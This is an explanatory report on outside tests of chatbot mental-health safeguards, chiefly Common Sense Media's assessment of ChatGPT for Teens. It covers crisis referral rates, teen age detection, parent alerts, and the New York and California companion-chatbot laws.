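Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI. They found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content but consistently missed other mental health conditions that affect young people. In later tests by Liao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 showed intense harm much less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

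Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the banner or the panel. To measure that, a tester would need to compare the same product with the feature on and off, and count how often it appeared for people at risk and for everyone else. Transluce found that banners were the main safety advantage of the consumer apps, which suggests that the banners add a route to help but don't do much to improve the answers.

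### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed outside check on OpenAI's fixes is the report *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August as a set of prompts, classifiers and settings for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. The institute had just finished testing ChatGPT's existing protections for teenagers, so it reran its test prompts after the launch.

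The mental health part had 390 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, then recorded what each answer contained:

| What the answer contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
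| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |

For suicide and self-harm alone, the share of answers with a hotline fell from 88% to 77% after the launch. The share with any resource stayed at 88%, so about one answer in eight still had none. Before the launch, nearly all answers contained at least one question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards, only 13% did.

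ChatGPT did much better at withholding harmful material. The institute found that it did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm, and the institute's clinical reviewers considered much of its advice sound. This evidence suggests that OpenAI has made more progress on this half of the gap than on the other.

This also helps explain why the test's results differ from OpenAI's own scores for teenagers. OpenAI mainly measures whether an answer breaks its policies. An answer that gives no information about methods and tells a teenager to talk to an adult might pass, even if a psychiatrist would also want it to include a hotline.

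The institute acknowledges that the fall in referrals may not be due to the teen mode, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the first round of tests, in July and August, and the second, in August and September. The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed, and all its testers used accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area. These limits weaken the claim that the launch made ChatGPT worse, but they don't account for the missing referrals after the launch.

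The institute's headline figure is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, but this covers conditions from depression to substance use and doesn't count advice to talk to a trusted adult as a resource. More referrals would not always be better. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the experts thought didn't need one, and people may stop reading a notice they see too often.

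OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that the tests did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI had reviewed a draft for factual errors, and the Youth AI Safety Institute made corrections where it thought them warranted. The institute receives money from philanthropy and from industry, including some companies whose products it tests, but says that it keeps full editorial control.

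The protections also depend on ChatGPT identifying teenage users. Testers registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as middle school and puberty. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. A teenager who enters a false birth date could therefore miss all of the teen version's safeguards.

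OpenAI listed break reminders among its safeguards in August 2025, but they rarely appeared in testing. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Alerts address cases where a system flags a risk but nobody who could help finds out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes alerts to parents by email, text message or push notification. To judge these alerts, or those sent to adults' trusted contacts, outsiders would need to know how often they miss a real crisis and how often they raise a false alarm. The best outside evidence is about missed alerts to parents.

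For the test in which no parent account received an alert, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures.

OpenAI replied that a parent's account must be linked to the teenager's for about three hours before alerts work, and it has since added this to its help pages. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

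OpenAI's objection has some merit, because accounts linked for less than three hours can't show whether the detection works. If only six accounts had been linked for long enough and none produced an alert, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 39%, at 95% confidence. With 13 accounts, the limit would be about 21%. Either rate would be low for explicit disclosures. The delay is also a weakness, because a parent who links the accounts out of sudden worry gets no alerts for the first few hours.

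Accounts that the institute used for weeks did produce alerts, four in all:

| Account | Prompts sent | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days |
| After launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour |

Dividing the number of alerts by the number of prompts would be misleading, because one alert can cover many worrying messages and some messages that call for a helpline referral don't call for contacting a parent. The faster alerts after the launch are an improvement, but two cases are too few to establish a typical delay. None of the post-launch alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no further alerts followed when the testers kept discussing the same subjects.

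The institute infers that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one disclosure. That would explain the results, and it would leave a teenager unprotected at the first disclosure. But the accounts differed in other ways. The new ones were free and some had only just been linked, while the ones that produced alerts were paid and had been in use for weeks. A fairer test would be to send the same disclosure from new and old accounts of the same type, all linked for at least a day.

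Faster alerts are possible in smaller products. When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so false alarms are less of a burden overall.

The institute recommends that teenagers not use the product for now, its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). That advice is based on the whole assessment, which also covers privacy, schoolwork and emotional dependence.

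### What the law requires after detection

Two state laws passed in 2025 require some of these measures. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires an AI companion to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation and self-harm. When the system detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

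California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires a crisis referral and a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and it lets anyone injured by a violation sue. Neither law requires the company to alert a parent or another contact.

The laws may not cover every chatbot. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, while New York's covers systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and carry on a personal dialogue. A company with a general-purpose assistant could argue that its product falls outside New York's definition in particular.

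California's law, unlike New York's, requires annual reports. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing harmful answers. The reports can't contain personal information, and the office must publish the data.

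The count of referrals will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 100,000 referral notices one year and 200,000 the next, it may have become better at detecting risk, gained users, or begun showing the notice to many people who didn't need it. The law doesn't require the company to report how many disclosures it missed or how many flagged conversations still received harmful answers, so it could comply without revealing the size of the gap between detection and action.
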